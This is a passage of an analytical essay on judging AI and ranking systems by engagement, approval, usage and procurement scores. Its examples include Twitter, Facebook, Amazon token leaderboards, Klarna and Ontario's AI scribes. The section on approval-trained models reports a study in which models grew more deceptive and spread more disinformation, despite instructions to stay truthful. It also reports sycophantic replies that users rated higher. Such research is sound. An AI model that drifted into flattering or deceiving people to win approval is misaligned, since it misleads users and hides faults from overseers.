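If engagement shows what people want, ranking posts by engagement should give them more posts they say they value. Milli and colleagues tested this in a preregistered audit of Twitter in February 2023. For each of the 806 US users they recruited, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about every post in random order, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

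The differences below are in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Posts that the algorithm chose expressed more anger (0.47), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards the author's political opponents (0.24) than the most recent posts. They also left readers feeling worse about their own political opponents (by 0.17). For political posts alone, the difference in anger was 0.75.

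Overall, people valued the posts the algorithm chose slightly more than the recent posts, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they valued the political posts it chose less, by 0.18. Asking people what they want is a more direct measure than counting clicks, but a company that looked only at users' average rating of their whole feed would have seen a small improvement and missed that they valued the political posts less.

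Milli and colleagues also reranked each person's posts, about twenty in total, by what the person said they valued. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. This part of the study was exploratory, and twenty posts is a small pool. The result suggests that a feed could match its users' stated wishes in a way that many other people would regret.

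The audit covered a single moment for each user, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also doesn't show that the ranking changed anyone's views for long. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on political hostility over up to three months.

### The case for engagement

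Engagement is often good evidence of value. People who find a product useless usually stop using it, and their behaviour may be a more accurate guide to their views than their survey answers. The audit's overall result, though small, gives this some support, because the algorithm's choices made readers feel slightly happier, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Critics have sometimes blamed algorithms for what people chose themselves. According to studies that Milli and colleagues cite, people often reached politically extreme YouTube channels through their subscriptions or links from other sites, although many believed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers there step by step. Engagement figures may therefore reflect real demand, even if outsiders dislike the content.

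Engagement is also a practical measure because users answer few surveys, but everyone who opens a product leaves a record of what they did. Researchers have proposed ways for companies to combine the two kinds of data. One method counts passive behaviour, such as watching a video, only to the extent that it predicts what people say they want. Another measures when people return to the service, on the theory that a later decision to come back is more deliberate than the next click.

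User approval is also useful in training. OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and it had good reason to want that information. Approval is most reliable when users can quickly tell a good result from a bad one and bear the consequences themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet formula will soon know whether the fix works. But a woman who asks whether her husband is manipulating her may never learn whether the answer was right, and the answer can also affect her husband, who can't rate it.

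### Models trained to win an audience

The GPT-4o update mixed user approval with many other signals. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on approval alone to see what else would change. The three tasks were selling a product, campaigning for a candidate and writing a social media post about a news story. Each task used 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for training, and another 1,024 for testing.

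The model wrote two messages about each item. Another language model, playing an audience of 20 different people, gave each person's thoughts on both messages and chose the one that person preferred. In one version, El and Zou trained the model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts. They then used GPT-4o to check the new messages for faults and had people verify a sample of its judgements.

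Both methods generally helped the models win over the simulated audience. The table gives the percentage of messages with each fault before and after training with text feedback.

| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
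| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Misaligned behaviour increased in nine of the ten comparisons. The best-known result is Qwen's 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 29%. Some of the faults were subtle. In one example, the news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80.

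The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look simpler than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs a gain in votes from Llama with a rise in disinformation from Qwen.

El and Zou checked one result with human judges, who compared product descriptions that Llama had written before and after training with text feedback. The judges preferred the later version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The share of descriptions that misrepresented the product had risen by only about 0.3 percentage points, so false claims can explain little of this preference. The model presumably learned mostly ordinary salesmanship. A company that tracked only sales would have seen a real improvement and missed the small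 rise in false claims.

Those lies would count as boundary violations, since American law prohibits deceptive marketing. They appeared even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. Unless someone checks whether a system is following an instruction, there is no warning when it stops. The models are small by current standards and the audiences were mostly simulated, so the percentages are weak evidence about the products people use today. But in those products too, a measure of persuasion does not show whether the persuasion was honest.

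Studies of real users also show that approval can favour faulty behaviour instead of exposing it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in all. Sycophantic replies about personal conflicts left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but people rated those replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm.

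### The longer record of social media

Social networks ran into these problems years before chatbots. In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its news feed would put less emphasis on content people consume passively and more on "meaningful social interactions" with friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on the site but get more value from it. To pursue this goal, Facebook gave extra weight to posts that drew comments and reshares. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported from internal documents that the company's own researchers had found that the change rewarded outrage, because angry posts draw many comments. Publishers and political parties had adjusted their posts in response.

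Facebook had thus named an outcome that sounded better than time spent, but measured it by another form of engagement. Two relatives arguing bitterly under a post would count as a meaningful interaction. Staff detected the problem and proposed fixes, but the company failed to act on what it knew. The *Journal* reported that Zuckerberg resisted some of the fixes because he feared they would reduce engagement.

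Courts have begun to judge the industry by a different standard. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the first case of its kind, brought by a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health problems. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

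YouTube argued that it is a video service, not a social network. Both companies also questioned whether the case conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 law that protects internet companies from liability for what others post. The woman's lawyers avoided relying on the content of posts and focused on design features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. They argued that these features could lead to longer and less intentional use. An engagement dashboard would count the longer use as success.

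The judge denied both companies' requests for a new trial in early June, and both appealed in July. Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial, this time with Meta and Snap as defendants, began on 28 October (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms*, 2026). The trial never reached a verdict because Meta settled two days later (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*) and Snap settled with two plaintiffs the following Monday (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Thousands of similar lawsuits remain.

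The case shows how long it can take to detect this kind of harm. The woman was a child when she began using the products and an adult when a jury heard her case, while the companies had daily usage figures throughout. The verdict concerns one person and is under appeal, so it cannot establish how much harm engagement-driven design does in general.

### Whose intent counts

The same objection applies to all of these examples. The companies had defined success as engagement or approval, they measured it precisely, and the systems delivered it. An argument about organisations with no success criteria would therefore not apply to them.

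Whether the systems were misaligned depends on whose intent is the standard. If Meta and YouTube wanted young people to stay longer and got that result, the products were aligned with the companies' intent. According to ABC News' summary, the jury found that YouTube had designed its platform to hook young users without concern for their well-being. That finding makes the verdict a weaker example of undetected misalignment, because a company that intended the result did not miss a departure from its intent.

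Judging the ranking by the user's intent gives a different answer, though not a simple one. People in the Twitter audit said they wanted fewer of the political posts the algorithm chose, so by that standard the ranking had departed from what they wanted. But in Twitter's internal experiments, users spent more time on the service when it ranked posts by engagement. Anyone who appeals to the user's intent therefore has to choose between users' behaviour and their survey answers. If a heavy user tells a friend that she wishes she could stop, that is a reason to prefer the survey answers, but not every user feels that way.

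A feed that gave people exactly what they asked for could still fail by the public's standard. The posts that participants said they valued still contained hostility towards political opponents, who also have a stake in the result. Law is one way to impose such a standard on a company that doesn't share it. A company can be found negligent even if its product did everything the company wanted, because the legal test is whether it took reasonable care.

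Harm to users or the public is evidence that a deployer failed to notice a system departing from the deployer's purpose only if the deployer wanted to avoid that harm. Companies usually say that they do, and their conduct sometimes supports this. OpenAI withdrew an update that users had rated well, which suggests that it wanted something other than approval. But conduct alone can't prove this, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies, because a company that cared only about its reputation might have done the same.

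OpenAI had put its intent in writing. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that the Model Spec already contained the instruction "don't be sycophantic", and the update departed from it. But OpenAI had no outcome criterion, because nobody had decided how to measure sycophancy at launch or how much would be too much, so it launched the update on the basis of user approval.

The GPT-4o case is therefore good evidence for a narrow form of the practical claim, that a company with a stated aim but no measure for it can base its decisions on a measure of something else. Sycophancy fell after OpenAI began to score it, which also fits the claim, although the company changed much else at the same time.

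Social media companies have mostly used the wrong criterion for success, or one that suited the company but was wrong for other people. Requiring them to define success in advance would achieve little, because they would name engagement. Facebook's 2018 change is a less clear case. The company announced a better goal, chose a poor measure of it and learned from its own researchers that the measure was failing. Its executives then had to decide how much engagement to give up to reach the goal.

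## Company rollouts judged by adoption, usage and time saved

A social network earns advertising revenue from engagement, but a firm that gives its own staff a chatbot or a coding agent doesn't earn income directly from their use of it. If the firm hasn't decided what the tool is for, it can still measure how many people use it, how much they use it and how much time they think it saves.

### How many firms track defined indicators

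Fewer than one in five organisations tracked well-defined key performance indicators (KPIs) for generative AI, according to AI Native Landscape's summary of the consultancy McKinsey's March 2025 survey report, which used data from July 2024. McKinsey's *The state of AI* describes the practice as tracking KPIs that give "insights into their adoption and ROI", or return on investment, so a firm that counted weekly log-ins could truthfully say that it did this. The description doesn't specify whether the firm chose its KPIs before launch, or whether any result would make it stop. The share of firms that set a success criterion before launch is probably lower still.

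*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Eighty per cent said that AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it. That 37% had barely changed in a year, although more organisations were using AI on a large scale.

Both answers can be true, because the time saved may go into tasks of little value or be lost when colleagues check the work. An Amazon engineer told The Guardian that pressure to use AI had led to worse code and "more work for everyone". People may also overestimate the time they save, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did. Or AI may have produced profit that nobody has traced to it. The survey can't separate these explanations, because respondents reported what they attribute to AI but not how they know.

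Time saved also leaves out side effects. Among middle managers and staff without management duties, 47% reported at least one strain from AI, such as mental fatigue or pressure to take on more work. The figure was only 31% among executives and senior managers, who are more likely to decide whether a rollout has worked.

### What the 95% figure measures

The best-known statistic on company rollouts is that 95% of generative AI pilots have no measurable effect on profit. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by MIT's Project NANDA. Between January and June 2025, the team interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Fortune (2025), which helped to spread the figure, described the sample differently, as 150 interviews and a survey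 of 350 employees.

Challapally and colleagues report that 60% of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. The other 95% includes the 40% that never evaluated such a tool, so it is not the failure rate for pilots. Of the organisations that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded. General-purpose chatbots did much better, as 50% of organisations had piloted them and 40% had implemented them, but Challapally and colleagues say that these mainly help individuals and do little for profit.

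The report also gives two definitions of success. Next to the figures, a successful tool is one that users or executives credit with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, it is one deployed beyond the pilot phase with measurable KPIs. Fortune wrote of pilots that achieve "rapid revenue acceleration", a much more demanding standard than either. The benefits office's assistant would meet the appendix's definition because it is past the pilot phase and has a measurable closure rate.

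BigDATAwire reports that critics have called the report overhyped or methodologically weak, but that even they accept that returns have been scarce. Silicon Canals calls the figure contested and says it rests on one study with a narrow definition of failure. Challapally and colleagues describe the numbers as only "directionally accurate" and warn that six months may be too short to judge a complex system. The report also recommends the kind of infrastructure for AI agents that Project NANDA develops.

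A more basic difficulty is that a company may report no measurable effect because AI had none or because nobody measured it. Let *s* be the share of organisations where AI raises profit, and *m* the share that could measure such a rise. If measurement is accurate, and equally common whether or not AI helps, the share reporting a measured gain is

*m* × *s*.

Challapally and colleagues asked executives whether they had observed "measurable ROI". Executives could answer no because AI had not helped their organisation or because they could not measure the gain. A reported 5% would therefore mean that AI helped 5% of organisations if all of them could measure the gain, 25% if one in five could, and 50% if one in ten could.

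One of Challapally and colleagues' interviewees, the head of procurement at a large pharmaceutical company, asked how to quantify the effect of a tool that helps a team work faster but won't "directly move revenue or decrease measurable costs". The company could benefit from the tool and still count among the 95%. The researchers think the difficulty of measuring benefits also affects what firms buy. Asked to divide an imaginary $100 between departments, executives gave at least half to sales and marketing, where results are easy to count. Yet some of the largest savings were in back offices, including $2–10 million a year from ending outsourcing contracts.

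Measurement is harder still when staff already use AI privately. Workers at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, but only 40% of the companies had bought a subscription. A corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool said she did her drafting in ChatGPT. If her firm compared lawyers who had the official tool with lawyers who didn't, it might be comparing two groups of ChatGPT users. If it then found no difference, it would learn little about whether AI helped.

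### Ranking staff by the tokens they use

In early 2026, several technology companies measured AI use in *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads or writes. A token is about three quarters of a word, and the number of tokens largely determines what heavy use costs. Some companies ranked employees by how many they used, and trying to use as many as possible became known as *tokenmaxxing*.

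At Meta, an employee built a ranking called "Claudeonomics" of the company's roughly 85,000 workers. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that it recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million for each worker. The total doesn't show what the tokens were used for. The ranking came down after the technology news site The Information wrote about it.

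Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and began tracking token use on internal leaderboards early in the year, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. One leaderboard, Kirorank, scored staff on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. Some employees responded by setting agents to work on pointless tasks. One admitted in 404 Media's *Amazon Shuts Down Internal AI Leaderboard After Employees Cheated* to cheating after managers told them they weren't using AI enough. Amazon had told staff that token use would not affect performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times they thought managers were watching it anyway.

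The employees who did this knew from the start. The Financial Times reported it on 12 May and Amazon closed Kirorank within weeks, so the practice probably lasted less than half a year before senior managers acted. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*.

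Amazon gave three explanations for closing the leaderboard. Treadwell said that it had created extra costs. According to the official announcement, as reported by 404 Media, it had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. A spokesperson said that employees had built it as a trial project and that the company had never formally approved it (Tech Newsday, *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*). All three may be true. But if nobody wrote down in advance what the leaderboard was for and when it should end, outsiders can't tell whether it achieved its purpose.

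The waste was visible because tokens cost money. By mid-June, AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were limiting employees' use of AI, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, gave the example of a company whose 20,000 developers each use $200 of tokens a month, a total of $4 million a month that no manager had planned for (ABC News, *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades*, 2026). If a company with a flat-rate subscription ranked its staff by number of chats, they could inflate that number just as easily, but the bill would not reveal it.

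Amazon replaced raw token counts with "normalised deployments", which track whether engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. The new measure is closer to what the company wants, and an agent that repeats steps without making progress shouldn't raise it. Somebody still has to decide which code is useful, and code that works may do nothing for customers.

### Klarna's customer-service assistant

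Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had much better measures than a token count. In February 2024, a month after launching an assistant powered by OpenAI, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The company also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat enquiries, and resolved problems in less than two minutes, compared with 11 before. Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profit that year by $40 million.

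The figures spread quickly. Fortune (2024) reported that the assistant seemed to have changed Klarna's hiring. According to Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, every company the firm talked to afterwards wanted to know how to get the same thing.

In May 2025, about 15 months after the announcement, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost in organising its customer service, and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people for customer service again but kept the assistant, which by early 2026 was doing the work of more than 850 agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Siemiatkowski planned for AI to answer the easy questions and for people to provide a premium service.

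It is unclear what first alerted Klarna to the problem. The launch figures could have looked just as good while quality was falling. Repeat enquiries drop when the first answer resolves the customer's issue, but also when customers give up. Equal satisfaction scores are also hard to interpret, because the assistant and the human agents may have handled different questions. The invented figures below show how a worse assistant can get the same satisfaction score as human agents.

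| | Assistant | Human agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions that are simple | 90% | 50% |
| Customers satisfied, simple questions | 85% | 90% |
| Customers satisfied, difficult questions | 35% | 70% |
| Customers satisfied overall | 80% | 80% |

The assistant does worse on both simple and difficult questions, and far worse on the difficult ones, but ties overall because most of the questions it gets are simple. Klarna could check for this by comparing satisfaction separately for each type of enquiry, or by sending a random sample of customers straight to a person. It would then need to decide how much worse the assistant could be before the savings stopped being worth it. If Klarna had set such a limit, the headline figures did not include it.

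### The limit that firms do set beforehand

It is hard to find public examples of a company that set a target outcome for an AI project, missed it and stopped the project for that reason. Companies have little reason to announce such decisions. This makes it difficult to compare firms that set criteria in advance with firms that don't, because the best evidence that criteria work would be these unreported cancellations.

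A budget is one limit that firms commonly set in advance. It sets a threshold, and usually a finance director has to act when spending exceeds it. Budgets clearly change what companies do. Besides the caps that Constantin describes, a fifth of the respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

A budget can show that a system costs too much, but not whether it does what the company wanted. A cap on tokens stops a useful agent as readily as one that an employee has set to do pointless work. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the organisations reporting the largest returns from AI were about three times as likely as others to say that costs had limited their use of coding agents. Those organisations may have been cutting work that was worth paying for.

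### Whether defining success makes projects succeed

People who advise defining success first usually promise that projects will then go better. Consultancies report figures that seem to support this strongly. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 92 respondents were "high performers", meaning they attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its value significant. They were twice as likely as others to say their organisation had defined processes for quantifying AI's impact. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) reports that organisations with clear accountability for AI outcomes had "established ROI" at more than three times the rate of those without it.

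But well-run firms tend to do many things well, including defining success. Imagine 100 well-run firms, of which 80 define success in advance, and 100 badly run firms, of which 20 do. Suppose that AI projects succeed in 60% of the well-run firms and 20% of the badly run ones, whether or not they defined success. Among the 100 firms that defined it, 52 succeed (48 well-run and 4 badly run). Among the 100 that didn't, 28 succeed (12 well-run and 16 badly run). The firms that defined success succeed nearly twice as often, although in this example defining it has no effect.

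The consultancies' other results fit this explanation. PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption* reports that every management practice tested in McKinsey's November 2025 edition was associated with higher value from AI, yet it describes tracking KPIs as contributing to value. In KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* (2026), 77% of organisations that were confident in their talent pipeline reported meaningful business outcomes, compared with 20% of the rest. That gap is even larger than the one for accountability, and it has nothing to do with success criteria. McKinsey's list of practices more common among high performers also includes making employees' use of AI a factor in managing their performance. If the list proved that firms should define success, it would also prove that they should monitor how much their staff use AI.

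Another problem is that a firm can hardly attribute 5% of its profit to AI unless it measures the effect. Suppose that 40% of projects succeed at every firm, but that firms with a measure recognise 90% of their successes and firms without one recognise 30%. The first group would report success in 36% of projects and the second in 12%, a threefold gap due entirely to measurement. Causation could also run the other way, if firms that already make money from AI find it easier to pay for measurement.

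Consultancies' comparisons can't settle the matter unless they publish their methods, including the exact questions, how they chose the sample, what counts as a return and whether they compared firms of similar size, sector and management quality. McKinsey publishes the dates, sample size and weighting, which is more than many do, but it compares high performers with everyone else without adjusting for other differences between them. Challapally and colleagues found that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time in their sample, compared with about 33% for tools built in-house, but they warn that the firms choosing each route may have differed to begin with. A company with many similar branches could run a better test by having a randomly chosen half write success criteria before a rollout, then having outsiders assess all the branches in the same way.

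The promise that success criteria will improve projects is also separate from the claim that they help firms detect failures. Criteria could help a firm notice that a system is failing without making the system better. The firm would then report more failures, as researchers did in the heart trials once registration became compulsory. If criteria help detection, firms that have them should report more measured successes, more measured failures and fewer unknown outcomes. A survey that publishes only the success rate can't show whether they do.

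### The case for counting use

Defenders of usage targets reply that a company can't learn what a tool is for until people have tried it. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, thought Amazon's rankings didn't sound healthy, but he told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of a salary on tokens and had become five to ten times more productive. Challapally and colleagues found that many of the strongest company deployments began with employees who had tried ChatGPT or Claude on their own.

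Amazon made a more careful version of this case in an October 2026 memo to its software engineers. According to *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026), Amazon wrote of measures such as token use and the number of code changes that "we are all aware of how deeply flawed these metrics are". It defended using them with judgement because long-term outcomes arrive late and are hard to isolate, and because the measures had so far correlated well with the outputs that matter. Amazon said managers should find out why some teams use AI least and check whether the heaviest users deliver more. It also said engineers who find that AI doesn't help should write down why, and that the company should treat this as a finding rather than a failure.

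Managers who use token counts this way can decide where to look, then leave the verdict to somebody who examines the work. Low use can be informative too. According to 404 Media's *Salesforce's Internal AI Leaderboard Has Teams Competing for Little Trophies*, Salesforce's dashboards showed that use of Agentforce, its own AI agent product, had fallen by as much as 65% in some teams. The figure doesn't show why, and staff may have moved to a better tool, but a company that sells the product would want to find out.

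The correlation Amazon relies on is weaker evidence than it seems. Teams that adopted AI early may already have been better teams, and the same confounding affects the consultancies' surveys. By Goodhart's law, the correlation may also disappear once people use AI to climb a ranking, as some did with Kirorank.

A usage target is easiest to defend when it is temporary and has an end date set beforehand, like the benefits office's exploratory months. Michael Chui of McKinsey observes that companies increasingly treat spending on chatbots as a normal cost of business, like office software, and few firms demand proof that email pays for itself. But unlike email, which only carries what people write, an assistant supplies some of the content, so its popularity doesn't guarantee that the content is right.

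### Low returns and misaligned behaviour

Most of the evidence about disappointing rollouts concerns money, and in much of it no misaligned behaviour went unnoticed. *The GenAI Divide* reports that staff often found the tools that never got beyond a pilot brittle or badly suited to their work. One executive complained that a tool was useful for the first week and then kept repeating the same mistakes. People noticed these problems and stopped using the tools, whether or not a KPI had been set.

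Amazon's pointless agents are a clearer case of misaligned behaviour. The agents did what individual employees told them to do, and nothing suggests a fault in the underlying models. But the company had deployed them to produce useful work, and they were using computing capacity on tasks nobody needed. An incentive caused this purpose divergence. Amazon discovered it without an outcome criterion, which counts against the universal version of the claim. The case gives some support to the practical version, because the leaderboard recorded the waste as success.

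Klarna's case is harder to classify. If the assistant answered difficult questions poorly, it did not behave as the company wanted. If its answers were fine but Klarna had kept too few staff for customers who needed to speak to a person, the problem was a staffing decision. Siemiatkowski's remark about cost fits either explanation.

The decline in code quality that one engineer described to The Guardian would be the most serious divergence of all if it is widespread. Amazon's counts of tokens and code changes would keep rising as the code got worse, and repairs would raise them further. A few engineers' accounts can't establish how common the problem is. Amazon could find out by tracking how often its AI-written code fails or needs rewriting within a few months, and comparing that with code its engineers wrote before.

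## Government rollouts and what auditors found

Auditors can ask a government department for the scoring sheets and test results from a disappointing rollout and publish them, whereas a company can keep such details to itself. Audit reports often show how a failure happened but can't establish how common such failures are, because auditors tend to look where they expect trouble.

### Ontario's AI scribes

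An *AI scribe* records a conversation between a patient and a health professional and drafts the medical note. Ontario's Ministry of Health started a programme to bring AI scribes to doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, drew up a list of approved vendors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how vendors got onto the list.

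Bidders first declared that their scribes met requirements such as security controls and comprehensive notes. Those that did moved to a second stage, where evaluators awarded up to 530 points. A bidder needed 371 points, or 70%, and no single criterion had a minimum.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
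| Security, including outside audits | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Controls on bias | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

To test accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals reviewed the resulting notes. Of the 20 vendors that won approval, 12 submitted notes with a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests or a finding of "no masses". Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both. Every approved vendor made at least one of these errors.

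These errors could hardly affect the decision, because accuracy carried only 4% of the points. A bidder that scored zero for accuracy could still earn 510 points, and one that scored zero for accuracy, security and bias could still earn 407. The average approved vendor would have passed by 22 points without any of its accuracy points.

Presence in Ontario, including ownership, local partnerships and the location of the headquarters, carried 30% of the marks. A company that scored zero there could earn at most 530 − 159 = 371 points, exactly the pass mark. It would then have failed if it lost a single point over a requested change to the contract, even if its scribe had made no mistakes.

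The general rule is simple. Let *w* be a criterion's share of the points and *t* the pass mark as a share of the total. A bidder with zero on that criterion can score at most 1 − *w*, so the criterion can block a bidder by itself only if

*w* > 1 − *t*.

With a pass mark of 70%, a scribe that scores zero for accuracy is certain to fail only if accuracy carries more than 30% of the points. Supply Ontario could have raised the weight of accuracy from 4% to 25% and still approved such a scribe. A minimum score for accuracy would have prevented this at any weight.

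Ontario's experience suggests that writing criteria down is not enough. Supply Ontario put its criteria in the request for bids, and its evaluators saw and recorded the errors. But it had not said how many errors of what kind would make a scribe unacceptable, so the errors only took a few points off a total score, and a bidder could make those up with other strengths. None of the criteria concerned what happens in a clinic, such as the share of notes that still name the wrong drug after a doctor has checked them, so they were not outcome criteria in the full sense.

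The Auditor General of Ontario recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security, privacy and bias, and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario rejected the heavier weights, arguing that the existing ones were appropriate given the mandatory requirements of the first stage. It agreed to set minimum scores in future AI purchases, which by the arithmetic above is the more useful of the two changes. However, in its reply it described the minimums as a way to emphasise security and privacy, and didn't mention accuracy.

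Supply Ontario's defence of the weights relies on the first stage, where vendors vouched for themselves. Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two doctors who use scribes, consider this reliance on vendors' word the audit's most significant finding, ahead of the invented content. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors had supplied no outside security audit or certification. In *If AI scribes were the test run* (Healthy Debate), Raza and Spithoff point out that physicians had been assured that approved scribes met provincial requirements for clinical functions. A doctor who saw a vendor on the list had no reason to suspect that it might have scored zero for accuracy.

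The accuracy test had its own weaknesses. Vendors processed the recordings offline and signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. Two consultations are also too few to estimate how often a scribe makes mistakes. The test also doesn't show how many patients ended up with the wrong drug on their record, because doctors can catch errors when they review the drafts. Under official guidance, doctors should review every draft, but the scribes didn't require them to confirm that they had.

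### Usage without a target

The same audit covered Copilot Chat, a Microsoft chatbot and the only generative AI website that Ontario had approved for its own staff. The ministry in charge of AI tracked how much staff used it. Between April and August 2025, Copilot Chat accounted for about 6% of staff use of popular generative AI websites, and unapproved sites accounted for the rest. The ministry had set no target, did not analyse why use was so low and did not report the figures to senior officials. The Auditor General of Ontario observed that this made it hard to tell whether the level of use was good or bad.

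The auditor recommended that the ministry set targets for the adoption of Copilot Chat, take steps to reach them and report on them monthly. Adoption is a proxy for the auditor's aim of protecting confidential information. Copilot Chat keeps what staff type within the government's systems, while other sites may store it and use it to train their models. But the ministry could meet an adoption target without reducing that risk. Suppose staff make 94 visits to other sites for every 6 to Copilot Chat. If visits to Copilot Chat rise tenfold and the others stay the same, its share rises from 6% to 39%, but the same amount of information leaves the government.

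The ministry says that Copilot Chat has since reached about 23,000 monthly users, out of roughly 55,000 staff. That count includes anyone who opens it once a month, even if they paste case files into another chatbot every day. The ministry's security software already recorded the length of queries and the size of files that staff sent to AI sites, which would have been a more direct measure. The auditor also told the ministry to block unsafe sites, which addresses the risk itself, and the ministry says it has blocked the riskiest ones.

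Ontario also wants to be the "most AI-enabled government in Canada", and for that ambition, adoption is close to being the goal itself rather than a proxy for it. But meeting a usage target wouldn't show whether people in Ontario get better services as a result.

A written requirement without a number caused a similar problem with Ontario's plan to verify identities online with face scans. The province's rules call for AI systems tested on representative data, but the vendor's own 2022 report described its test group of 214 people as too small. The ministry did not challenge this. If a minority made up 5% of the population, a representative group of that size would include about 11 of its members. Even if the system wrongly rejected one in ten people from that minority, there would be a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) that it rejected none of the 11. If the requirement had specified the largest acceptable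 gap between groups, the ministry could have calculated how many people it needed to test. The ministry says it has since used a phased launch with more diverse users and kept alternatives such as in-person verification.

Ontario's approval process for its own AI projects required something like a success criterion in advance. Ministries had to state the outcomes they expected, and a steering committee reviewed their proposed metrics before endorsing a project. But the ministry in charge had not yet decided who would track projects after endorsement, or when, so no one would be obliged to compare the expected outcomes with the actual ones.

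### Two evaluations of one British trial

From October to December 2024, 20,000 employees at twelve British government organisations tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. One of the organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, also ran its own evaluation, so two reports cover the same tool in the same months using different methods.

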